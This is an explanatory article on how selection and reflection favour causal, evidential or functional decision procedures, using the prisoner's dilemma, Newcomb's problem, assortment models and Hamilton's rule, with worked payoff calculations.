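# Evolutionary and competitive selection of decision procedures among interacting agents

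## What does it mean for selection to act on a way of deciding?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given its beliefs and goals. Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members meet, earn payoffs that depend on what their partners do, and become more or less common according to those payoffs. The two fields overlap where agents differ in their decision procedure, the rule that turns beliefs and goals into a choice. Procedures that earn their users more in these meetings may spread. The agents can be animals, people, firms or computer programs. Philosophers have long argued over which procedure is rational. Whether a procedure would spread is a separate question, and the answer depends on who meets whom, what they earn, and how earnings change each procedure's share of the population.

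Much of the work uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) gives each player 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. These are the standard payoffs from here on. They are equivalent to starting both players at 4 and having each cooperator give up c = 3 to provide the partner with a benefit b = 6. Two cooperators then end with 4 − 3 + 6 = 7 each, a lone cooperator with 4 − 3 = 1, and a lone defector with 4 + 6 = 10. A player loses 3 by cooperating whatever the partner does, yet two cooperators are each 3 better off than two defectors.

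The other standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already studied the agent and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. In the usual version, 99% of its past predictions were right.

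### Four kinds of agent

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. In the dilemma against an exact copy of itself, a causal agent reasons that its choice has no effect on the copy's, and that defecting brings 3 more either way. Both therefore defect and get 4 each. In Newcomb's problem, the boxes are already full or empty, so the causal agent takes both. A 99% reliable predictor will usually have foreseen this, and Topper puts the agent's expected winnings at $11,000.

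Evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected outcome conditional on its being chosen. An evidential agent facing its copy treats its own cooperation as strong evidence that the copy cooperates too, so it cooperates and gets 7. In Newcomb's problem it takes one box and expects $990,000. The same reasoning can favor cooperation when the partner is not an exact copy. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* considers a partner who is 80% likely to choose as the agent does. At the standard payoffs, cooperating with such a partner has an evidential value of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, and defecting has one of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2.

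*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both causal and evidential decision theory. A functional agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is run or predicted. Two copies run the same function, so a functional agent playing its copy considers only joint cooperation and joint defection, and it cooperates. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem for a similar reason, since an accurate predictor has in effect already run the function. Against a causal agent, whose choice does not depend on this function, Topper's functional agent defects.

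Commitment differs because it fixes an agent's later behaviour in advance, so the agent does not weigh the acts when the time comes. Even a causal agent would commit to taking one box if offered the chance before the prediction, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, because the commitment would then cause the predictor to fill the box. Timing also matters in the dilemma. If an agent binds itself to cooperate and someone then copies it, the copy inherits the binding and each earns 7. A private binding made after the copying changes only one of the two choices, so a causal agent has no reason to make it.

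The difference between the three unbound procedures lies in what the agent imagines varying. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express it in a common notation. With U for the agent's payoff, the three agents maximise:

- causal: E[U | do(act), observations]
- evidential: E[U | act, observations]
- functional: E[U | do(rule)]

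The "do" means that the agent imagines setting the item from outside, so the item carries no information about what normally produces it. The functional agent sets its whole rule for turning observations into acts, and it does not condition on what it has observed. It also treats a twin's rule as a consequence of its own.

Two further problems separate EDT from FDT. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put in the million only if it expected the agent to take just one box after seeing the money. In the smoking problem, a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless.

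| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma against a copy | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Dilemma against a causal agent | defects | defects | defects |
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Transparent Newcomb's problem | two boxes | two boxes | one box |
| Smoking with a common cause | smokes | abstains | smokes |

Each label covers a family of theories. Yudkowsky and Soares concede, for instance, that refined versions of EDT recommend smoking in the smoking problem and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

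### How payoffs change a population

Suppose now that a large population contains cooperators, in share p, and defectors, and that an agent's number of successors is proportional to what it earns. Write W for a type's average payoff and W̄ for the average over everyone. The cooperators' share in the next generation is then p × W(cooperators) / W̄. When the changes are small, the same idea gives the replicator equation, here in its simplest form:

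dp/dt = p × (W − W̄)

A type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) also divides by that average, W̄, which affects the speed of change but not its direction.

If half the population cooperates and partners meet at random, a cooperator earns ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4 on average and a defector earns ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. The population average is 5.5, so the cooperators' share falls from 50% to 0.5 × 4 / 5.5, or about 36%. Repeating the calculation gives 23%, 11%, 4% and 1%. The average payoff also falls, from 5.5 towards the 4 that defectors earn among themselves.

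Cooperators would have declined from any starting mix of the two types. Under random meeting, both types draw their partners from the same pool, so each receives the benefit of 6 with the same probability p. Cooperators earn 1 + 6p and defectors earn 4 + 6p. The difference is the cost of 3, so the replicator equation becomes dp/dt = −3p(1 − p), which is negative whenever both types are present. If agents also had some income from elsewhere, the decline would be slower but would not stop.

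When everyone cooperates, p(1 − p) is zero and nothing changes, because the equation can only multiply types that already exist. This lasts only until a defector appears. The biologist John Maynard Smith's notion of evolutionary stability rules out such cases. A type is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a small number of any rival type cannot invade. This requires the common type to earn more against itself than the rival earns against it. If those two payoffs are equal, the common type must earn more against the rival than the rival earns against itself. Defection is evolutionarily stable, since a defector earns 4 against a defector and a cooperator earns only 1. Cooperation is not, since a defector earns 10 against a cooperator and another cooperator earns only 7.

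The definition doesn't guarantee that any single type will meet it. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a resource of value V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its payoff by C, which is greater than V. A dove retreats from hawks and shares with doves. Hawks do well among doves and badly among hawks, an example of frequency dependence, in which a type's payoff depends on how common it and its rivals are. The population settles at a share V/C of hawks. With V = 2 and C = 4, half are hawks and half are doves, each with an average payoff of 0.5. Rock-paper-scissors has no evolutionarily stable strategy at all. Competition between decision procedures may resemble the dilemma, with one winner, or Hawk-Dove, with a lasting mix, depending on the payoffs the procedures bring one another.

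Which way of deciding selection favours also depends on who meets whom. Random meeting is a strong assumption, and it fails when agents tend to meet relatives, neighbours or copies of the same program. The usual measure of this departure is assortment, r, which is the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector meets one. If half the population cooperates, and cooperators meet cooperators 70% of the time while defectors meet them 30% of the time, then r = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Random meeting gives r = 0, and r = 1 when everyone meets only their own type. Assortment describes the pattern of meetings, not what agents believe about them, but it can reverse the result just calculated for random partners.

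### Behaviour, preferences and procedures

The types in that calculation were fixed behaviours, and no agent decided anything. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger 2023) contrasts individuals like these, programmed by evolution to play a strategy, with individuals who inherit preferences, understand the situation, and choose for themselves. In the second case, selection acts on preferences through the choices they lead to.

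Moving selection from behaviours to preferences can reverse a result. In one of Alger's examples, two people share a fishery and choose how hard to fish, and each one's effort lowers the other's return. Among fixed behaviours, the evolutionarily stable effort is 4, which gives each person a payoff of 16. Suppose instead that people carry preferences and can see each other's, and that a spiteful newcomer ranks outcomes by its own payoff minus half its partner's. The newcomer fishes harder, at about 4.52. The ordinary payoff-maximiser responds by reducing its effort to about 3.87, and the newcomer earns slightly more than 16. Individuals who care only about their own payoff therefore lose ground, even though no rare fixed behaviour could have invaded.

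A decision procedure is distinct from both preferences and beliefs. If a causal agent and an evidential agent each care only about their own payoff and believe their partner is a copy, the causal agent defects and the evidential agent cooperates. A causal agent that values its partner's payoff at more than half its own also cooperates with a copy, because the partner's gain of 6, multiplied by that weight, exceeds the cost of 3. It then behaves like the selfish evidential agent, although its preferences and procedure both differ. With a stranger whose choice has no connection to theirs, the altruistic causal agent still cooperates, whatever the stranger does, while the selfish evidential agent defects.

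Payoffs depend on what agents do, so the reasoning behind an act affects payoffs only if it changes some act. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* gives the example of a man who may ask a woman out because he overrates his looks, or because he knows he is plain and asks anyway. Selection can therefore favour one procedure over another only if they lead to different choices in the problems that actually occur.

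A procedure therefore has a payoff only relative to a mix of problems. For example, if one encounter in ten is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, an evidential agent gets 3 more than a causal agent in those encounters, or 0.3 more per encounter on average. If another tenth are smoking problems, in which the pleasure of smoking is worth 5, the evidential agent abstains for no benefit and loses 0.5 per encounter on average, so the causal agent comes out ahead overall. A functional agent, which cooperates with its copy and also smokes, beats both in this mix, but a different mix could rank the three differently.

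Biologists often skip the question of mechanism and assume that selection will have produced the best behaviour. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* calls this the behavioural gambit and describes a case that fits it badly. If one option is rewarded 70% of the time and another 30%, most animals choose them in roughly those proportions. This makes them right 58% of the time, while always choosing the better option would make them right 70% of the time. One possible explanation is that selection favoured a learning rule that does well overall, and that the lost accuracy here is a by-product. *Smart Representations* (2022) applies the same idea to games by letting whole "choice mechanisms" compete across many games. Agents that represent a situation in terms of regret, rather than the fitness at stake, can then have an evolutionary advantage.

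The difficulty of the problems also affects which procedures evolve. In the simulations of *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies* (2015), hard tasks tended to produce agents with elaborate ways of combining information. Agents given simple tasks became simpler over time, even though the simulation did not penalize complexity. These agents gathered evidence rather than predicting one another, so the result applies to CDT and its rivals only by analogy.

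### Selection and reflection

The replicator equation does not require genes, because types can spread by imitation as well as by reproduction. The economist Karl Schlag showed that the equation describes a population in which each player looks at a randomly chosen other and, if the other earned more, adopts its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Selection can also work by replacement, as when an operator retires the programs that earn least and runs more copies of those that earn most, or by retraining, which adjusts a single agent so that whatever earned more becomes more likely. MacDermott and colleagues note that AI systems suit this analysis unusually well, because others can duplicate or inspect their code and weights, and because training influences which decision theory a system comes to follow.

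These processes differ. Imitators cannot adopt a strategy that nobody around them uses, whereas learners who know the whole game can. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also notes that some learning rules more sophisticated than imitation fail to eliminate strategies that are worse in every circumstance. But in all of these processes, agents act and receive payoffs, and then the mix of procedures shifts.

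Unlike selection, reflection lets an agent revise its procedure before acting. The agent uses its current procedure to judge which procedure it would do well to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that a causal agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem can conclude that cultivating a disposition to take one box is rational, because the disposition will cause a favourable prediction, while still holding that taking one box is itself irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the same agent would refuse a binding promise not to smoke in the smoking problem, since the promise would not improve its chances of survival. Reflection can thus distinguish the two cases before the agent has lost anything in either.

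An agent that reflects on its decision procedure also judges it by the standard it already uses. A causal agent that learns of Newcomb's problem after the predictor has studied it sees nothing to gain by changing, because changing can no longer affect what is in the box. Under selection, if agents that take one box keep winning the million and earnings determine who gets copied, their share grows, whether or not any of them could give a causal reason for the choice. Reflection has the advantage on problems that have not yet come up, because selection has no payoffs to act on. But an agent that misjudges how well others can predict it may reason its way into a worse procedure and find this out only when the payoffs come in.

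## When like meets like, does selection reward evidential reasoning?

Under random meeting, cooperators lose from every starting mix because both types draw their partners from the same pool. If like tends to meet like, each type has its own pool, and its average payoff must be calculated from that pool. In 1994 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* that philosophers already had the right formula in Richard Jeffrey's definition of evidential expected utility, from his book *The Logic of Decision*.

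With random meeting, a type A earns on average

W(A) = Σ pr(B) × (payoff of A against B)

where the sum runs over every type B that A might meet, and pr(B) is B's share of the population. All types use the same weights. The statistician Leonard Savage calculated expected utility in this way, with one set of probabilities for the states of the world, whichever act the agent was considering. Once meetings are non-random, the population shares no longer give the chances of meeting each type. The correct weights are the conditional pairing proportions, pr(B | A), meaning the fraction of A's meetings that are with B:

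W(A) = Σ pr(B | A) × (payoff of A against B)

Jeffrey's formula has the same form, with acts in place of types and the agent's beliefs in place of frequencies. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, summed up the contrast in two slogans that pair random meeting with Savage and correlation with Jeffrey.

### Max and Moritz

Skyrms's example has two prisoners, Max and Moritz, with payoffs that differ from the standard ones. Each gets 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Max thinks that Moritz is very like him, and gives a probability of 0.9 to Moritz's doing whatever he himself does. The evidential values are then:

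- cooperating: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81
- defecting: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64

An evidential Max cooperates, and a causal Max defects, since defecting pays more whatever Moritz does.

The payoffs can also be read as numbers of offspring, and the probabilities as pairing proportions. If 90% of each type's meetings are with its own type, cooperators average 0.81 offspring and defectors 0.64, so the cooperators' share grows. If the same population met at random and half its members cooperated, cooperators would average 0.45 and defectors 0.8.

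The two readings are not quite interchangeable, though. Every mixed meeting involves one cooperator and one defector, so both types must have the same total number of mixed meetings. If 80% of the population cooperated and each type met the other in a tenth of its meetings, cooperators would have 8 mixed meetings per hundred agents and defectors only 2, which is impossible. Both types can therefore meet their own kind with probability 0.9 only if the population is evenly split. Max, however, can think himself 80% likely to cooperate and still regard Moritz as 90% likely to match him either way.

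Modeling a population over time requires an assumption about how the pairing proportions change as the shares of cooperators and defectors change. The simplest is that assortment stays constant. Max and Moritz's figures give an assortment of r = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. At that level, cooperators earn more than defectors whatever their shares, so they take over from any starting mix.

### When the pairing depends on the mix

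Assortment need not stay constant. In another of Skyrms's models, agents pair up in two stages. They first meet at random, and cooperators who find each other stay together. Everyone else goes back into the pool for another random draw, and plays whoever comes up. Let p be the share of cooperators. A cooperator finds another at the first stage with probability p. The pool for the second draw then contains all the defectors but only the unlucky cooperators, so cooperators make up p / (1 + p) of it. Over both stages,

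- a cooperator plays a cooperator with probability p + (1 − p) × p / (1 + p) = 2p / (1 + p)
- a defector plays a cooperator with probability p / (1 + p)

Cooperators are thus always twice as likely as defectors to end up with a cooperative partner. When cooperators are rare, they still do badly, because even the doubled chance is small. Setting the two average payoffs equal gives 1.8p = 0.6 + p, so the tipping point is p = 0.75. Cooperation spreads to everyone if the share of cooperators starts above 75%, and defection does if it starts below. Both outcomes are stable once established.

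The result depends heavily on the payoffs. At the standard payoffs of 7, 4, 10 and 1, cooperators never get ahead under the same two-stage pairing. Assortment in this model is p / (1 + p), which is at most one half, and cooperators need more than that because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 3 and raises its partner's by 6. With Skyrms's payoffs, cooperators need less assortment when cooperation is common, because a lone defector gets only 0.1 more than it would from mutual cooperation.

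For the Max and Moritz payoffs, the average earnings in an evenly split population are as follows.

| Pairing | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.45 | 0.80 | defection |
| Two-stage | 0.60 | 0.73 | either, with a tipping point at 75% |
| Constant assortment of 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.64 | cooperation |
| Perfect correlation | 0.90 | 0.60 | cooperation |

Skyrms drew two general results from this framework. One is that selection can favour a strictly dominated strategy, one that earns less than some rival against every possible partner. Cooperation in the dilemma is an example. Under random meeting, the replicator dynamics always eliminates such strategies.

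The other result concerns perfect correlation, in which everyone meets only their own type. Each type's average payoff is then its payoff against itself. Skyrms calls a type strictly efficient if this payoff is higher than every other type's, and selection must carry such a type to fixation. In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, random meeting led to an even mix of hawks and doves earning 0.5 each. Under perfect correlation, hawks fight only hawks and average −1, while doves share with doves and get 1, so doves take over the whole population and the average payoff doubles.

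### Ratifiability

Jeffrey did not accept that evidential theory should tell prisoners to cooperate, so in the 1983 edition of his book he added a further condition, which he called ratifiability. An agent should choose an act that would still look best to it after it had decided on that act. Suppose Max decides to cooperate and takes this decision as his evidence about Moritz. He now thinks Moritz is 90% likely to cooperate, whether or not he himself carries out the decision. Cooperating has a value of 0.81, while defecting at the last moment has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the decision to cooperate is not ratifiable. If Max decides to defect, he thinks Moritz is only 10% likely to cooperate. Defecting is then worth 0.64 and switching to cooperation 0.09, so the decision to defect is ratifiable.

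This argument assumes that once Max knows his decision, his act gives him no further information about Moritz. If the two men were also prone to the same last-minute slips, a slip by Max would be evidence that Moritz had slipped too, and cooperation could be ratifiable after all.

Skyrms applied the idea of ratifiability to populations. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best given that the agent has settled on it. Analogously, a strategy is adaptively ratifiable if it earns more than the population average whenever a large enough share of the population has adopted it. When individuals meet at random, this is equivalent to Maynard Smith's evolutionary stability, which Skyrms's notion extends to correlated meetings.

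The two versions of ratifiability give opposite results for Max and Moritz. Suppose assortment is constant at 0.8 and almost everyone in the population cooperates. Cooperators earn 0.9, while a rare defector meets cooperators in only about 20% of its meetings and earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Cooperation is therefore adaptively ratifiable. Defection is not, because a rare cooperator among defectors earns 0.72 against their 0.6. The results differ because Max, after deciding to cooperate, imagines defecting against the partner a cooperator would have, whereas a defector in the population gets the partners that defectors have. In the two-stage model, both strategies are adaptively ratifiable, so there is a tipping point.

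### Does a successful cooperator have to reason evidentially?

Biologists often predict what selection will produce by asking what a rational animal would do if it wanted as many offspring as possible. In a prisoner's dilemma with enough assortment, selection favors cooperation, so this shortcut fails if rational agents never choose dominated acts. It seems to work if the imagined animal reasons evidentially, because the expected number of offspring it calculates for each act is also what determines which type spreads. That alone does not show that evidential reasoners will themselves spread.

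Skyrms's result does not fully support that conclusion. Pairing proportions are frequencies, and they affect the number of offspring whether or not any agent knows about them. An insect that cooperates by reflex earns 0.81 in the population described above, and so does a causal agent that cares enough about its partner to cooperate. Skyrms writes that the real players in evolutionary game theory are the strategies, because they persist while individuals come and go. A strategy here is a way of behaving, and many kinds of reasoning can produce it.

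Selection in simulations has also produced a different kind of cooperator, one that is mistaken about the payoffs. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) placed agents on networks in which each had three neighbours, and let the way they represented the payoffs evolve. The agents came to misrepresent the Prisoner's Dilemma in ways that helped them cooperate, although each acted selfishly and rationally given how it saw the game.

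An evidential agent's conditional credences must also match the pairing proportions, or it won't choose the behaviour that does best. An agent that knows itself well may have good reason to hold different credences. Suppose a population is evenly split at the standard payoffs, and 80% of each type's meetings are with its own type because the agents mostly meet relatives. Cooperators average 5.8 and defectors 5.2. An evidential agent that knows it comes from a cooperative family expects its partner to cooperate with probability 0.8, whether or not it cooperates itself. It therefore defects, because its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 from defecting and 5.8 from cooperating.

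The agent is right that it will average 8.8. But if its descendants inherit the habit and mostly meet one another, they will face the same partners that defectors face and average 5.2. A single deviator gains while its relatives still cooperate, and that gain shrinks as more of them deviate.

### The tickle defence

The reasoning that led this agent to defect is an instance of the tickle defence of evidential decision theory. The name comes from a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in its little finger exactly when the million is in the box. After checking for the tickle, the agent learns nothing more about the box from its own choice, so it takes both boxes while still reasoning evidentially. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has something that works like the tickle. Any common cause of the prediction and the choice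 can affect the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, because a rational agent acts on nothing else. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore already has the evidence its act would have given it. Eells called a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires a metatickle. An evidential agent that knows the relevant metatickle should smoke in the smoking problem and take both boxes in Newcomb's.

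Eells said little about how an agent comes by this self-knowledge. Skyrms had modelled deliberation as a drift in the agent's probability of choosing each act, towards whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. He assumed that an agent's act stops being evidence about the box as the agent becomes certain what it will do. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that starts out undecided drifts towards one box. As it becomes surer, the gap shrinks between its probability of finding the million if it takes one box and its probability if it takes both. When the gap has fallen to 0.001, the two acts have the same value, because 0.001 times the million equals the $1,000 in the other box. The agent stops there, almost sure of taking one box. Only an agent that begins nearly certain of taking both boxes ends up taking both, so the tickle defence failed on Skyrms's model.

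Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the problem is the assumption that the evidence fades only as the agent becomes certain. An agent that finds two acts equally good, while its act would still be evidence about the box, can learn more by thinking about its own inclinations. Huttegger therefore lets the conditional probabilities move towards each other as deliberation goes on, however undecided the agent is. The agent ends up taking both boxes from any undecided starting point, even if it leans towards one box at first, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the correlation once it has faded enough. The point where Skyrms's agent got stuck is fragile, because weakening the correlation slightly further is enough to tip the agent towards two boxes.

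Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, worked out how far this conclusion depends on the details of deliberation. Suppose one act yields a in the good state and b in the bad state, and the other yields c more in each. An evidential agent is indifferent between them when the probability of the good state given the first act exceeds its probability given the second by c / (a − b). In Newcomb's problem, that is 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001. If the two probabilities are equal, the agent prefers the second, dominant act, however its deliberation made them equal.

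The standard dilemma has the same structure, with a = 7, b = 1 and c = 3, so an evidential agent cooperates only while it sees a gap of more than 0.5. An agent that believes its partner is 80% likely to match its choice starts with a gap of 0.6 and leans towards cooperating. Once deliberation reduces the gap below 0.5, it leans towards defecting, and it eventually defects. Selection has the same threshold, since cooperators earn more than defectors here when assortment exceeds 0.5, as the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule for relatives also implies. But assortment depends on who meets whom, and an agent doesn't change it by reflecting on its own motives. In a population with assortment of 0.6, selection therefore favours cooperators even though a sufficiently reflective evidential agent defects.

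Not every problem leads a reflective evidential agent to a definite act. Khan's main case is Death in Damascus. Tereza learns that Death will come for her tomorrow, and she can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death is good at predicting where she will be. Surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and fleeing subtracts 1. Staying and fleeing are equally good when the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and the probability that he is there if she flees add up to 0.9. Staying is better if the sum is higher, and fleeing is better if it is lower. Suppose the two probabilities approach each other in equal steps, which Khan considers plausible but not the only possibility. Their sum then stays constant, so her starting beliefs determine her choice. If she begins with 0.01 and 0.99, the sum is 1 and she stays. If she begins with 0.05 and 0.8, the sum is 0.85 and she flees. A causal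 agent that deliberates as the philosopher James Joyce describes ends up instead with a 0.474 probability of fleeing.

In problems like this, two lineages could follow the same evidential procedure and face the same payoffs but behave differently because they began with different beliefs. If one died out, that would not be evidence against the procedure they shared. Similarly, in Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, an agent that treats its partner's move as independent of its own plays hawk if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a dove, and dove otherwise.

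### When self-knowledge runs out

The philosopher David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also cover partly rational agents, whose choices are influenced by more than their beliefs and desires, or who cannot tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before they act. Huttegger replies that evidential and causal theory should each be compared at their best, and that causal theory may also ask too much of imperfect agents, who would have to identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship. He allows that deliberation may not remove the whole correlation. An agent may believe that a predictor knows more about how it decides than it knows itself. Such an agent doesn't take itself to be acting purely on its own reasons, and it may go on taking one box.

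Huttegger's reply works well for the question of which theory gives better guidance, but it is weaker for selection, which acts on the agents that exist, many of whom have poor access to their own motives. An evidential agent that suspects hidden influences on its behaviour keeps treating its act as evidence about its relatives. If the gap it sees stays above 0.5, it cooperates, and in the population with 80% like meetings it averages 5.8. A more self-aware evidential agent defects and averages 5.2. Self-knowledge is a disadvantage there but helps in the smoking problem, where the self-aware agent smokes and the other gives up a harmless pleasure for nothing. Causal agents defect and smoke in either case.

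The tickle defence is harder to apply to exact copies than to relatives. Suppose a program notices that it is inclined to cooperate and concludes that its copy is too. If it then reasons that its own defection would not change what the copy does, the copy reasons the same way and also defects. Their acts stay correlated even when each knows its own inclination, because they also share the step from inclination to act. If one could depart from its inclination while the other did not, they would not be exact copies. Deliberation can plausibly persuade an evidential agent not to cooperate with a relative that merely resembles it, but the agent still has reason to cooperate with an exact copy, however well it knows itself.

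## Is helping relatives or copies a matter of values or of decision procedure?

An evidential agent helps an exact copy because its own choice is evidence about the copy's choice. Biologists explain help among relatives without mentioning evidence. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed that selection can favour an act that lowers the actor's fitness by c and raises a relative's by b, provided that rb > c, where r measures how closely the two are related. A gene that makes its bearer help a sibling can spread because the sibling may well carry the same gene. The rule doesn't specify the helper's values or decision procedure. The helper may care about its sibling, or it may care only about itself and use a decision procedure that leads it to help anyway.

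### Deriving Hamilton's rule

Skyrms derives the rule from the conditional pairing proportions. Writing C for cooperators and D for defectors, and starting everyone at 4 as in the standard case, the average payoffs are

- W(C) = 4 − c + b × pr(C | C)
- W(D) = 4 + b × pr(C | D)

The difference between cooperators' and defectors' expected payoffs is b × [pr(C | C) − pr(C | D)] − c. The bracketed term is the assortment r, so cooperators earn more than defectors exactly when rb > c. The derivation assumes that cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, whatever the partner does.

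At the standard payoffs, the rule requires 6r > 3, so r must exceed ½. For full siblings, r is exactly ½. If a rare dominant gene causes the helping, a carrier's sibling also carries it with probability ½, while a non-carrier's sibling almost never does. The rare helpers then average ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4, the same as everyone else, so helping neither spreads nor declines. It would spread if the benefit were 7 instead of 6. A grandparent's relatedness to a grandchild is only ¼, so the benefit must be more than four times the cost. For exact copies, r = 1, so any benefit larger than the cost is enough.

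Kinship is only one way to produce the correlation. Hamilton wrote in 1975 that it makes no difference whether altruists settle together because they are related, because they recognise one another, or because the same gene affects their choice of habitat.

Hamilton also described a quantity that individuals might appear to maximise, which he called inclusive fitness. It is an individual's own offspring, minus those due to the behaviour of others, plus the effects of its own behaviour on others, each multiplied by r. At the standard payoffs this gives 4 − 3 + 6r for a cooperator and 4 for a defector, so cooperators again do better when 6r > 3. Skyrms explains that this accounting works because the help an average cooperator gains through the correlation equals the help it gives through the correlation, so subtracting one and adding the other leaves the total unchanged.

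### Two agents, one behaviour

A causal agent can behave exactly like a selfish evidential one if it values its partner's payoff at r times its own, where r is the assortment. At the standard payoffs, either agent loses 3 by helping, and its partner gains 6. The causal agent values that gain at 6r. The evidential agent also counts 6r in favor of helping, because the probability that its partner helps is higher by r if it helps, and the partner's help is worth 6 to it.

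Both agents help when 6r > 3. With r = 0.75, each values helping 1.5 more than not helping, and with r = 0.25, each values it 1.5 less. The number r is part of the causal agent's values but part of the evidential agent's beliefs. An observer who recorded only when each one helped could not tell them apart.

The same ambiguity arises when we start from the decision procedure. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term superrationality for cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent because this makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. Oesterheld applies the idea to agents elsewhere in a very large universe, and argues that to gain the most from such cooperation, everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of all the participants' utility functions. An agent that did this for selfish reasons would look benevolent to an outsider.

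### When two helpers gain less than the sum

The two agents match because the costs and benefits add. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton’s Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, examined what happens when they don't add. In their model, r is constant and an infinite population reproduces asexually. Each organism is either altruistic or selfish, and its behaviour is fixed at birth. Okasha and Martens also imagine two rational players in the same game, give both the same utility function, and look for the Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. If the equilibria coincide with what evolves, organisms will behave as if they were maximising that function.

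With additive payoffs, a player's own payoff fails this test, since rational players who care only about that never help. Inclusive fitness, taken here as one's own payoff plus r times the partner's, passes. Mutual help is the only equilibrium when rb > c, and mutual refusal is the only one when rb < c. But another function passes too. The biologist Alan Grafen proposed it in 1979:

U(i, j) = r × V(i, i) + (1 − r) × V(i, j)

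Grafen's function averages the payoff an agent would get if its partner acted as it does and the payoff it gets given what the partner actually does. With additive payoffs, helping raises both this function and inclusive fitness by rb − c, whatever the partner does. The result therefore fits both functions equally well.

Okasha and Martens then add an extra payoff, d, which each player receives when both help. It can be negative, as when one sentry is nearly as good as two. Take b = 6, c = 3, d = −1.8 and r = 0.75. Two helpers now earn 7 − 1.8 = 5.2 each, and the other standard payoffs stay the same. If p is the share of helpers, a helper meets another helper with probability 0.75 + 0.25p, and a non-helper meets one with probability 0.25p. The averages are

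- helpers: 1 + 4.2 × (0.75 + 0.25p) = 4.15 + 1.05p
- non-helpers: 4 + 6 × 0.25p = 4 + 1.5p

Helpers and non-helpers both average 4.5 when p, the share of helpers, is one third. Helpers do better below that share and worse above it, so the population settles there.

The rational players can be put through the same calculation, with q for the probability that the partner helps.

| What each player maximises | Value of helping | Value of not helping | Probability of helping at equilibrium |
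|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1 + 4.2q | 4 + 6q | 0 |
| Own payoff plus 0.75 × partner's | 8.5 + 0.6q | 7 + 3.75q | 0.48 |
| Grafen's function | 4.15 + 1.05q | 4 + 1.5q | 0.33 |

Players who maximise inclusive fitness help too often because they underestimate the loss from both players helping. Each one treats its partner's act as fixed, so when a third of the population helps, it expects its partner to help in a third of cases. Helpers in that population actually meet another helper 83% of the time, because players tend to be paired with others who act as they do. The inclusive-fitness maximiser also counts three quarters of its partner's loss when both help, but this is not enough to correct the underestimate.

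When d is positive, inclusive-fitness maximisers make a different error. With d = 1.8 and r = 0.25, selection favours helping only if more than 78% of the population helps, but inclusive-fitness maximisers prefer to help once more than 67% do. If 70% helped, each maximiser would therefore see helping as the better choice while selection was reducing the number of helpers.

Skyrms had found a similar failure in Hamilton's shortcut of adding r times the partner's payoff. In his example, partners get 2 each if both defect and 3 each if both cooperate, while a defector paired with a cooperator gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. For clones, r = 1, and the shortcut turns these payoffs into 4, 6, 8 and 8, which resembles Hawk-Dove and predicts a lasting mix. But clones meet only their own type, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation takes over. In Okasha and Martens's terms, this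 game has d = −3. Grafen's function gives the right result because at r = 1 it equals what a type earns against itself.

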